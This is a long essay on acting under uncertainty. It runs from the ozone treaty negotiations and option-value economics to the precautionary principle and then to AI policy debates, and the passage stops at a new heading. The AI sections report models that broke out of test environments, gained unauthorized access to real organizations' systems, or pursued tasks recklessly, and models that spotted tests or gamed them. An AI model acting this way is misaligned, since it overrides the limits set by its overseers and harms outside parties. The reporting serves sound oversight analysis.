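The United States asked for cuts of up to 95 percent, and the European Community offered a freeze. The final figure of 50 percent was a political compromise. Sunstein adds that scientific evidence at the time suggested a 50 percent cut would keep ozone loss very small. He also quotes Parson, who thought the most important reason for the size of the cut was that "an activist faction of U.S. officials" had taken an extreme position and held it for months.

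A change in the European Community's leadership helped too. A committee of the past, present and future chairs of its environment ministers set its initial positions, and the chair rotated every six months. Haas explains that in 1987 Britain was no longer on the committee, so the committee could support stricter controls, although Britain could still block a decision in the full group.

The Protocol required countries to freeze CFC consumption from July 1989, cut it by 20 percent from July 1993 and cut it by 50 percent from July 1998. It froze halons from about 1992. Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports, so a country could not meet its target by buying from abroad. Developing countries could increase their use up to a set level for ten years before making their own cuts. The treaty would take effect only after at least eleven countries, with two-thirds of world consumption,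 had ratified it.

Trade measures dealt with the EPA's fear in 1980 that other countries would simply produce more CFCs. Within a year of the treaty taking effect, members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside it, and restrictions on products containing CFCs would follow. A country that stayed out would lose much of its export market. These rules also gave DuPont some of the protection it wanted against foreign competitors.

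The treaty also required members to review the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using the latest scientific, technical and economic information. If they could not reach a consensus, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of the members' consumption could tighten the limits on substances already covered, and the change would bind all members. Governments could therefore accept a 50 percent cut without agreeing that it was the right amount. In 1990 they used the first review to replace it with a complete phase-out by 2000.

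### Theory, evidence or interest

Benedick saw the Protocol as a preventive measure that governments had taken on the basis of theory, and he titled his January 1988 article in *The Washington Post* "The Ozone Treaty: Acting Before the Disaster". Critics of this view raise three objections. Maxwell and Briscoe think that diplomats gave too much credit to a new environmental awareness and too little to the interests of a few chemical companies. Sunstein attributes American support mainly to a favorable comparison of costs and benefits. Lieberman, a critic of climate treaties, disputes in *Doomsday Déjà Vu* that the Protocol was a success and points to the difficulties and inequities of enforcing it around the world.

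Benedick is right about the scientific basis, since governments signed before scientists had settled the cause of the ozone hole, and negotiators used models to help choose their limits. Sunstein's explanation does not contradict this, because nearly all the benefits in the American calculations were predicted.

But the theory had been available since 1974, and governments had declined to act on it for most of that time. They acted after unexplained ozone loss over Antarctica had made the theory more frightening and the largest manufacturer had found a way to operate under controls. Governments adopted the Protocol without waiting for proof, but it is weaker evidence that theory alone can persuade them to restrict something valuable, since they did not do so in the early 1980s, when they had only the theory.

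## When waiting for better evidence is worth its price

It is fairer to judge the delay of the early 1980s by what people could have known in 1980, before anyone had reported the ozone hole. The hole made the delay look foolish, but a reasonable decision can turn out badly. Economists had been working on the general problem since 1974, the year of Molina and Rowland's warning, asking how much it is worth giving up today to keep a choice open until better information arrives.

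### Option value

The first papers on the subject were about development projects and their environmental costs. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) used the example of a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) looked more generally at activities whose environmental costs are uncertain. Both papers concluded that when better information is on its way, even a decision maker who does not mind risk should be more reluctant to take an irreversible step than the average costs and benefits suggest.

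*The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* (Fisher and Krutilla, 1983) gives a short proof that waiting for information can have value, and invented numbers show how it works. Suppose a tract of wild land will be worth 10 if developed and either 4 or 14 if left wild, with equal odds, so 9 on average. An owner who expects to learn nothing more should develop it. But if research will soon reveal what the wild land is worth, an owner who waits can keep it wild if the answer is 14 and develop it if the answer is 4, which gives an average of 12. The extra 2 is the option value, the gain from being able to choose after the research is done. Developing the land at once gives up that gain, so it makes sense only if starting early brings in more than 2.

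The option value is never negative, because

E[max(W, D)] ≥ max(E[W], E[D])

Here W is the value of the wild land, D is its value when developed, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. Someone who picks the better use after new information arrives does at least as well, on average, as someone who has to pick before.

Releasing CFCs was the irreversible step in the ozone dispute. A landowner who waits for information leaves the land alone, but a government that waited for information about CFCs let companies keep adding gas that would stay in the air for decades. On this result alone, the prospect of better science was a reason to emit less in the meantime, though DuPont and the European Commission had treated it as a reason to put off controls.

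The proof assumes that the owner will learn what the land is worth whether or not anyone develops it. If the owner could learn this only through development, a little development might be worthwhile as an experiment. Fisher and Krutilla, writing in the middle of the stalemate, rejected the same argument for CFCs, that releasing more of them would eventually show whether ozone declined. Refrigerators release most of their gas only after people scrap them, and skin cancer takes further years to develop. By the time the experiment gave a result, much more harm would already be on its way.

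### Money spent on controls

Spending on controls can also be irreversible, since a factory that has replaced its machinery to avoid CFCs can't get its money back if the theory proves wrong. Kolstad (1996) compared both kinds of irreversibility in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*. Uncertainty might be a reason to emit less for now, in case the damage is permanent, or to invest less in controls, in case the equipment turns out to be useless.

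*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) uses an example to show how waiting can be the better choice. Ending all emissions of a pollutant costs $2 billion. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, but after ten years this will change to either $10 or $30, with equal odds. At a discount rate of 4 percent, ending emissions now is worth $2.5 billion, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis favors it. But that analysis omits the option of waiting ten years and paying for controls only if the damage turns out to be $30.

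The table compares acting now with waiting, in billions of dollars. The extra cost of acting now is the spending that waiting is expected to save. The extra benefit is avoiding the pollution damage that waiting would allow.

| Assumptions | Extra cost of acting now | Extra benefit of acting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of the pollutant breaks down each year | 1.33 | 1.24 | Wait |
| 1% breaks down each year | 1.33 | 1.49 | Act now |
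| 2% breaks down, and 90% of the control cost is recoverable | 0.73 | 0.82 | Act now |
| 2% breaks down, and the later damage is $0 or $40 a ton | 1.33 | 0.82 | Wait |

The two rates of breakdown happen to match those of the two main CFCs, about 2 percent a year for CFC-11 and 1 percent for CFC-12. With Pindyck's other numbers, a regulator should wait on CFC-11 and act at once on CFC-12. A longer lifetime alone can therefore change whether a regulator should wait. Because those other numbers have nothing to do with CFCs, the result doesn't show what the EPA should have done.

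In the last row, greater uncertainty surprisingly makes waiting more attractive. The average damage is still $20, but the good outcome is now better, so a government that had already paid for controls would regret it more. The bad outcome has no such effect on the timing, because the government would then pay for controls anyway. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle".

Saphores and Carr reached a different conclusion about uncertainty over the environment. When that uncertainty is small, the two irreversibilities have opposing effects and there is no simple result, but when it is large enough, a government should cut emissions immediately. So neither side could win the CFC argument just by pointing to uncertainty, because the answer depended on what was uncertain and how much of the spending a government could reverse.

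The EPA's 1980 freeze was closer to being reversible. Pindyck explains that a policy is partly reversible if its cost is a stream of payments that can stop. If the theory had been disproved, the EPA could have issued more permits, and the payments would have stopped. Making companies scrap working refrigeration equipment would have been much harder to undo.

### The break-even probability

A simpler example shows how likely a theory has to be before a government should act on it. Controls cost 10, and after a decade everyone will know whether the theory is true. If it is true, waiting that decade does harm worth 60, and the government still has to pay for the controls. If it is false, waiting does no harm.

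Acting now costs 10 in either case. Waiting costs 70 if the theory is true and nothing if it is false, so if p is the probability that it is true, waiting costs 70p on average. Acting now is cheaper when

10 < 70p, or p > 10/70, about 14 percent.

Now suppose that the government can recover 6 of the 10 if scientists refute the theory. Acting now then costs 10 if the theory is true and only 4 if it is false, or 4 + 6p on average. This is less than 70p when

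p > 4/64, about 6 percent.

The decade might also bring no answer. Suppose a second decade without controls would do another 60 of harm if the theory is true, and ignore everything after that. If the government waits until the end of the first decade to impose controls, it suffers any harm from the delay and learns nothing. If it never imposes them, the expected harm is 120p. The choice is therefore between controls now and no controls, and acting now is better when p exceeds 10/120, about 8 percent.

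| What the decade brings | Recoverable if the theory is refuted | Act now if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A clear answer | Nothing | 14% |
| An even chance of a clear answer | Nothing | 11% |
| No answer | Nothing | 8% |
| A clear answer | 6 of the 10 | 6% |

Someone who thinks the theory has a 10 percent chance of being true should wait if an answer is coming and money spent on acting can't be recovered, because waiting costs 7 and acting costs 10. If no answer is coming, they should act, because doing nothing costs 12.

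The table also shows the effects of both irreversibilities. If the government can't recover its money, the prospect of an answer raises the threshold from 8 to 14 percent. If it can recover 6, and keeps the controls unless scientists refute the theory, the same prospect lowers the threshold from 8 to 6 percent. The two effects cancel out when the government can recover about 4.5.

With these numbers, early action is better because the harm from delay is six times the cost of controls. If the harm were only 10, the first threshold would be 50 percent, and a government could reasonably ask for much better evidence.

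Nobody in 1980 had a good estimate of the harm from delay, but we can calculate how large it had to be to justify a production freeze. Rand estimated that a freeze would cost no more than $342 million over the decade. By the first formula, someone who gave the theory only a 10 percent chance of being true should still have supported the freeze if, were the theory true, waiting would do more than about $3.1 billion in harm, nine times the cost of the freeze. At the $3 million per life that the EPA later used, that is about a thousand deaths, or a few thousand after discounting, since they would come decades later. Only harm that an American freeze would prevent counts toward this threshold, and that depended partly on whether other countries followed.

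Few informed people put the theory's chance of being right as low as 10 percent. The low end of the NAS's latest range for the eventual ozone loss was 5 percent. A clear answer within ten years also looked unlikely, because the predicted loss was too small to detect that soon. So the freeze passes this test fairly comfortably. Deep cuts in refrigeration and solvents are a harder case because they would have cost much more and companies could have recovered less.

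The example treats the theory as either true or false, but the real question was how much ozone would disappear. For a range of possible losses, the average harm over that range replaces 60p. A low estimate, such as the NAS's 2 to 4 percent in 1984, would then reduce the benefit of acting but not eliminate it.

### Whether better science calls for more caution

Arrow, Fisher and Henry were mainly concerned with losing choices that would later be unavailable. When pollution builds up, each ton also adds directly to later damage, whatever choices remain open. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) models this problem. People enjoy using a product now, but part of what they use stays in the environment and may prove toxic. Two societies face the same risk, but only in one will scientists learn more about the damage before the second period begins. The paper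 examines which society should use less of the product today.

The prospect of learning more has two opposite effects on a society's willingness to make sacrifices now. People will be able to adjust their behavior to what they learn, so they expect to be better off later and have less reason to sacrifice now. But their future well-being will also depend more on what they learn, and prudent people prepare for that uncertainty by sacrificing more now.

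The second effect is stronger only if "prudence" is more than twice risk aversion. If v is the value that people get from consumption, economists define the two as

risk aversion A = −v″/v′

prudence P = −v‴/v″

Risk aversion (A) measures how much people dislike a gamble, and prudence (P) measures how much more they save when the future becomes riskier. For a common family of value functions, an extra dollar is worth c^(−γ) to someone who already consumes c. This gives A = γ/c and P = (γ + 1)/c, so the condition P > 2A becomes γ < 1. The condition therefore holds only if doubling people's consumption reduces the value of an extra dollar by less than half.

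It is unclear whether real people meet this condition, because Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100. In their numerical example with γ at 0.5, the prospect of good information cuts today's use from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 if people cannot clean up what they have already released. With γ at 1, the prospect of learning makes no difference unless cleanup is impossible. With γ at 2, it tends to increase today's use, although being unable to clean up has the opposite effect.

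Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) replied in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that such conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The prospect of learning always favors caution when they are met, but it may also do so when they aren't. They thought the exceptions were special cases of little practical importance.

This result only compares a society that expects to learn more with one that has the same doubts and expects to learn nothing. A society with γ above 1 may still have excellent reasons to restrict a dangerous gas, but the prospect of better science might not be one of them. So in 1980, neither side could settle the matter by saying that scientists would soon know more.

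### The precautionary principle

Lawyers and diplomats have tried to express the case for early action as a general rule. One likely source, according to Morris, is the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or principle of foresight, which became part of environmental policy in the 1970s. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under this principle, when serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments should not put off cost-effective measures just because the science is not fully certain.

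This is the weak form of the precautionary principle. It rules out one excuse for inaction but doesn't require a government to act. The strong form requires precautions whenever an activity poses a plausible threat of serious harm, even if scientists have not established cause and effect.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form forbids both action and inaction. Regulations have risks of their own, so a rule against plausible risks also forbids the regulations it requires. He thinks people overlook this because they tend to focus on one danger at a time. CFCs are a good example, since they had replaced toxic or flammable refrigerants. The strong form would require a government to restrict CFCs to protect the ozone layer, but also forbid it from restricting them if companies might go back to the older gases.

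Steel (2014), in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, treats this as half of a dilemma. The other half is that the weak form of the principle is trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions.

The charge of triviality is less convincing for 1980. DuPont's officials were then emphasizing that nobody had detected any ozone depletion, and the weak form would at least have made that a poor argument by itself. They could have replied that they were asking for a measurement, not full certainty. The requirement that measures be cost-effective would also have left plenty to argue about, especially over cuts by one country alone.

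Steel considers several ways to rescue the strong form and finds most of them inadequate. A minimum standard of evidence doesn't help, because the side effects of a regulation may meet the standard too. Nor does considering only the danger at hand, as when a surgeon prescribes antibiotics to prevent infection and ignores drug resistance, because there is no good reason to ignore a plausible harm just because a doctor or regulator set out to prevent a different one. A third idea, that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, works against regulation, since a government that regulates is acting and would be responsible for any harm it caused.

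The most promising reply is proportionality, which means matching the precaution to the risk. Steel thought earlier versions of this idea were too vague and added a consistency requirement, under which the level of evidence and harm that justifies a precaution must not also count against it. A freeze on CFC production would probably have met this requirement, because it would have left existing supplies available for refrigerators and nobody had comparable evidence that it would cause comparable harm. A rapid return to ammonia in people's kitchens might not have met it.

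The philosopher Stephen Gardiner took a narrower approach in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). He began with the maximin rule, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Because this rule is far too cautious on its own, he restricted it to cases where, in Steel's summary, people know nothing about the probabilities, the precaution is sure to prevent a catastrophe, it requires little sacrifice, and every alternative might lead to catastrophe.

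This avoids Sunstein's contradiction, but Steel objects that the conditions make the decision too easy. Many other rules would give the same advice, so the easy case doesn't show which rule to follow in harder ones. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also rejects Gardiner's approach and argues that a collection of practices from navigation captures people's ideas about precaution better than a single principle.

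The CFC case supports this criticism. The spray ban met the condition about cost, but American action alone could not guarantee the ozone layer's safety, and by the end of 1979 the NAS had attached probabilities to its estimates. The 1980 freeze fit Gardiner's rule less well because it had a real cost. The rule would therefore have given officials little help with their decision.

### False alarms

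Anyone who acts on unproved theories will sometimes restrict something harmless. A government that acts at a threshold of 14 percent might face seven threats, only one of them real. Controlling all seven costs 70, the same as the damage the real threat would do if the government waited. The government breaks even although six interventions were unnecessary. A record of false alarms is therefore weak evidence against early action if each precaution is cheap compared with the harm. False alarms matter more if the precautions are expensive, or if people stop believing the warnings.

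American officials had heard several warnings about ozone by 1980. Lieberman writes that aircraft exhaust, nuclear tests and nitrogen fertilizers were also suspected of damaging ozone in the early and mid-1970s, and that the concern about aircraft exhaust helped end government funding for an American supersonic airliner. It is hard to say whether that concern was a false alarm, because predictions kept switching between the aircraft reducing ozone and increasing it.

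Lieberman thinks people greatly exaggerated the CFC threat too, and points out that scientists had not measured the feared long-term rise in UV-B by 1988, when the Ozone Trends Panel reported. But governments then phased out CFCs, so the larger losses the theory predicted never had a chance to occur, which can make a precaution that works look unnecessary afterward.

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Steffen Foss Hansen, Martin Krayer von Krauss and Joel Tickner collected 88 cases that critics or experts had described as unnecessary regulation. They judged that only four were false alarms: the American responses to swine flu in 1976 and to a corn disease, and restrictions on the sweetener saccharin and on irradiated food. Many of the others involved real risks, unsettled science or products that nobody had regulated.

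This is good evidence that critics are often too quick to call something a false alarm. It doesn't show how common false alarms are, because the researchers started from a list of complaints rather than a sample of all precautionary rules. Some mistakes may also never be discovered, since companies have little reason to pay for research on a product they can no longer sell.

### Small chances of enormous harm

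When the possible harm is enormous, the break-even formula justifies controls even if the harm is very unlikely. If a decade's delay might do harm worth 60,000 instead of 60, controls that cost 10 are worthwhile at a probability of about one in 6,000. If the harm might be worth 60 million, a probability of one in six million is enough. Nobody can reliably tell such small probabilities apart for an untested theory, so advocates could justify almost any precaution by imagining a large enough disaster.

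Opponents can do the same, for example by claiming that restricting refrigerants has a tiny chance of disrupting the food supply and causing mass starvation. To avoid this, most philosophers who defend some version of the precautionary principle require the threat to be a realistic possibility. They don't agree on exactly what counts as realistic, but a tested mechanism is a much better reason to take a threat seriously than the size of the imagined harm.

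By that standard, CFCs were a realistic threat by 1980, since laboratory and balloon measurements already supported much of the mechanism. The NAS's estimates of ozone loss ran as high as 28 percent, which was alarming but would not have ended life on Earth. Supporters of the freeze could therefore argue for it without relying on a tiny probability of unlimited harm.

They could still have given the upper end of that range extra weight. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends giving the worst outcomes more weight without ignoring the others. Its argument rests on risk-avoidance, a willingness to accept a somewhat lower average result for protection against the worst ones, rather than on a dislike of unknown probabilities. Someone with that attitude in 1980 could have supported stricter controls than the break-even formula implies, but would have had to accept higher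 costs if the loss turned out to be small.

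## The same dispute over advanced AI

Governments now face a similar choice over general-purpose AI, systems that can write text, program computers and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some harms from these systems are well documented, including fraud and sexual images made without the subject's consent. Others are still predictions, the most serious being that people could lose control of AI systems altogether. Officials must decide how far such a prediction can justify limits on a technology that about a billion people use.

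### The evidence dilemma

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this problem the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research written with guidance from more than 100 experts, some of them nominated by governments. AI systems improve quickly, but researchers need time to find out how they affect society. A government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious damage. The report does not recommend a policy.

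They give several reasons why the evidence comes slowly. Tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use and at exploiting loopholes in tests, so a reassuring result is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. Developers have commercial reasons to keep information to themselves. For risks that depend on future capabilities, researchers rely on modeling, controlled laboratory studies and theory.

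Some developers have already acted without conclusive evidence of harm. In 2025 several added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues judged in a February 2026 survey that existing AI systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the project, told Transformer that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). The survey covers evidence published before December 2025, so it does not cover the incidents of summer 2026.

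### The case for evidence first

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent AI catastrophes. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected in an open letter that there was "little scientific evidence of harm" of the kind the bill addressed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote both statements as examples of an evidence-based approach to policy that they think can go badly wrong.

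People can hold that view without believing that AI is safe. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, thinks governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of earlier computer systems. If a chatbot tells a would-be poisoner only what a search engine would, restricting the chatbot makes nobody safer. Casado's firm invests in AI companies, but his test is sensible for misuse. It is much less helpful for loss of control, because no earlier technology provides a baseline.

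The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a more basic objection. In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, they call it meaningless to estimate the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could match people at most kinds of thinking. "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions," they write. An insurer can price fire risk because many houses have burned down, but nobody has a record of earlier societies that built AGI. If they are right, a government has no probability of harm to compare with a break-even threshold. They conclude that policymakers should avoid basing commitments on speculative estimates.

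The lack of data on past AI catastrophes is a strong objection to any precise estimate of the risk. But it undermines low estimates as much as high ones, so it cannot show that the danger is small enough to ignore. Forecasters can also predict something new by testing the separate parts of a mechanism, as chemists did with CFCs. It is therefore fairer to ask how far anyone has tested the steps from today's models to a catastrophe than to ask how often such catastrophes have happened.

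*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers, including Narayanan, took a more moderate position. It reserved its high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy", which leaves room for cheap or reversible measures based on weaker evidence.

Members of the group have since urged governments to help produce the missing evidence. They want developers to test models with outside help before release, and to tell both officials and the public more about their safety practices. They also want a system for reporting harms after release, similar to the one the US government runs for cyberattacks. Outside researchers would get legal protection, because they now risk a ban or a lawsuit if they get past a model's safeguards to study them.

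The group also recommends strengthening defenses that are weak with or without AI. Better computer security would be worth having even if AI never made hacking easier, and so would checks on companies that sell biological materials. A government can adopt these measures without agreeing with any forecast about AI, which is probably the most useful idea on this side of the debate.

### The case for acting on incomplete evidence

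Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence, but they argue that the available evidence is a biased sample. Researchers study what they can measure, what they have access to and what interests them, so a government that regulates only on existing evidence will keep neglecting the problems they don't study.

One example is Bing Chat, an assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023 and that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them, and outside researchers could not learn much from the episode. No rule required a report, and publishing one would have hurt the company's image.

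Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Developers can train a model to stop making openly hostile remarks about a group of people and check that it has stopped, but the model may still associate different groups with different words in subtler ways. A review of standard tests meant to show whether AI systems are harmless found that many of them mostly measured general capability.

A good safety record may be weak evidence that an unprecedented disaster won't happen. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine successful missions before its crew died on the tenth, and Casper and colleagues think the successes encouraged engineers to neglect warnings. They fear that AI could likewise bring years of visible benefits and no major harm before a sudden disaster.

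They also distrust the industry's part in the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organizations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. In one study, most computer science professors had taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. The 2024 article on evidence-based policy did not disclose company ties held by five of the seventeen people who wrote it. It later carried a general notice that some of them had unlisted affiliations.

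Industry money is a good reason to read this research carefully, but we can't infer from it which way a particular result is wrong. Some AI companies publish alarming findings about their own products. Researchers who study catastrophic risks also depend on the subject for their careers.

Casper and colleagues print unlabeled statements from a 1965 hearing on tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action and Lofgren's letter, and invite readers to guess which is which. The statements are hard to tell apart, which shows that a call for more evidence is easy to abuse. That doesn't prove Lofgren wrong, because people who correctly doubted a false alarm would have used similar words. Casper and colleagues cite only historical cases in which the danger turned out to be real, namely tobacco, acid rain, ozone and climate.

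### Regulating first for information

Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it supports adopting process rules, because a lack of information is a reason to require more of it.

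They propose fifteen measures of the second kind, none of which requires a government to decide beforehand which danger is real. Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks. Developers would register their most advanced systems, assess the risks, let outsiders assess them, monitor the effects after release and report serious incidents. They would also document their security, their use of computing power and any procedures for shutting a system down. The law would protect whistleblowers.

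A company can currently be better off not writing down its worries, because lawyers may use an engineer's email about a design flaw against it in court. If the law required the documentation and let courts compare it with that of competitors, a careless company would look worse than a careful one. Casper and colleagues expect developers to respond by improving their safety practices, even though the rules would require only paperwork.

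Casper and colleagues reply to two objections. The first is that the measures would burden developers, and they answer that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this voluntarily. The second is that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones. They answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. The second reply is better, because the first underestimates the burden of external risk assessments, which require companies to show sensitive research to outsiders.

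A February 2025 comparison covered seven jurisdictions and fifteen goals. The European Union fully met nine of the goals and partly met five more. The United States had met only one, with its national AI safety institute.

The two camps want many of the same things, including outside testing, disclosure and incident reports, but they disagree about whether governments should also restrict AI while the information comes in. Joe Benton left Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to join METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that agents smarter than any living person may exist within a couple of years, that humanity may not survive the transition, and that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. On that timetable, rules that only collect information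 could easily come too late. People who expect slower progress have much less reason to worry about spending a few years gathering better evidence.

### If-then commitments

After his veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. They published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. One of the group's three leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had also signed the 2024 article with Bommasani. The group counted theory, simulation and historical experience as evidence, as well as observed harm. They pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. Their recommendations resembled Casper's list and included disclosure, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents.

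Another way to handle the dilemma is to agree on the response before the evidence arrives. In an if-then commitment, a developer or government names a possible finding and what it will do in response. For instance, if tests show that a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the developer will not release it without safeguards that block such requests. People who disagree about when a danger will appear, or whether it ever will, can still agree on what to do if it does. Skeptics who expect the condition never to be met give up little by signing.

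Most leading developers have made promises of this kind, and most of these promises are voluntary. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Such a framework usually describes how the company will manage risks as its models improve.

The trigger is hard to choose. Suppose a company tests its models every three months and needs six months to build the safeguards. A model might cross the trigger just after a test, and the safeguards would then be ready nine months later. So the trigger has to be at least nine months of progress below the dangerous level. If progress then doubles in speed, the same gap lasts only four and a half months, and the safeguards are ready four and a half months late. An if-then commitment therefore needs its own forecast of how fast capabilities will grow.

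An if-then commitment also needs someone to judge whether its condition has been met. DuPont's pledge to stop making CFCs was an early commitment of this kind, and it didn't provide for an outside judge. AI companies define their thresholds in more detail, but they still write and revise those thresholds themselves. According to the contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the company had updated two thresholds since its previous report, one for the automation of AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons.

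### Incidents during tests

In the summer of 2026 the debate gained a new kind of evidence. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that the disclosure led the company to search its own records, and that it found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems.

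The search covered about 141,000 transcripts, which are logs of what a model did during a test, but it missed some transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, and a Claude model reviewed the 9.2 million flagged in the first pass. Anthropic found no other case as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

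All four incidents happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally limit a model's hacking, as is usual in such exercises. The partner told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models therefore had some reason to think that nothing they touched was real, and one could blame the people who set up the tests. Anthropic accepted this argument only in part. It judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment.

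That excuse doesn't apply to a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The model was asked to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. The safeguards were off in this test too, so we can't infer from the rate of about one in five how often the publicly released models would behave this way.

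Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier documents. Developers had therefore seen them in tests before they affected outsiders, which is some support for taking laboratory findings seriously.

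The incidents are fairly strong evidence that capable models sometimes ignore the limits people set for them, but much weaker evidence for a catastrophe, because none of the models is known to have sought lasting power and the damage was limited. Benton thinks it was partly luck that Anthropic had no incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face.

They also support the demand for rules that produce information. Evidence of the January incident sat in Anthropic's records for about seven months. The company started looking only after a competitor's disclosure, found the case only on a second look, and in many places could have kept quiet about it. A government that waits for this sort of evidence depends on somebody searching for it and publishing the result.

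### Outside reviews of the companies' claims

In its August report, Anthropic tried to show that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low. According to a blog post titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment here means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The report lists several ways the assessment could be wrong. For example, models might hide their abilities better, or recognize tests more often, than Anthropic believes.

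METR published a review of that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the safeguards or the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly brief and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but made no redactions.

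People who want evidence of harm before regulation can cite this conclusion, since independent evaluators looked for a serious present danger and did not find one. But a risk that is low because models are weak will not stay low as they improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. If both trends continue, the models' weakness will provide less reassurance, and tests will be less able to detect the change.

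A second part of the August report dealt with the worry that AI that speeds up AI research could help build its successors so quickly that people lose track of the dangers. Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this in its safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

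Some of the evidence on the speed of AI progress is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. This safety concern may well be sincere, but the secrecy is also convenient for a company with competitors, and outsiders can't check METR's reasoning without the evidence.

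On November 10, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Its policy allowed either an observed or an expected speed-up to count, and the company said it was relying on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A leading developer therefore applied its own safety rule based on a forecast. Such a rule also leaves considerable room for judgment, since METR thought that models from July could already have met the threshold.

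Evaluators are wary of promising too much. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September and did not try to check whether the model complied with Anthropic's thresholds. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a broader pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part voluntarily.

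Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is premature to talk of verifying companies' safety claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safe or only taught it to pass the tests. She wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more concrete evidence and publish it so other scientists can reach their own conclusions. METR would gain work from this, but that doesn't weaken her point about methods.

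She also reports that, after the incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed some of their training to improve safety. Both companies acted voluntarily and could speed up again.

### What the law requires before harm

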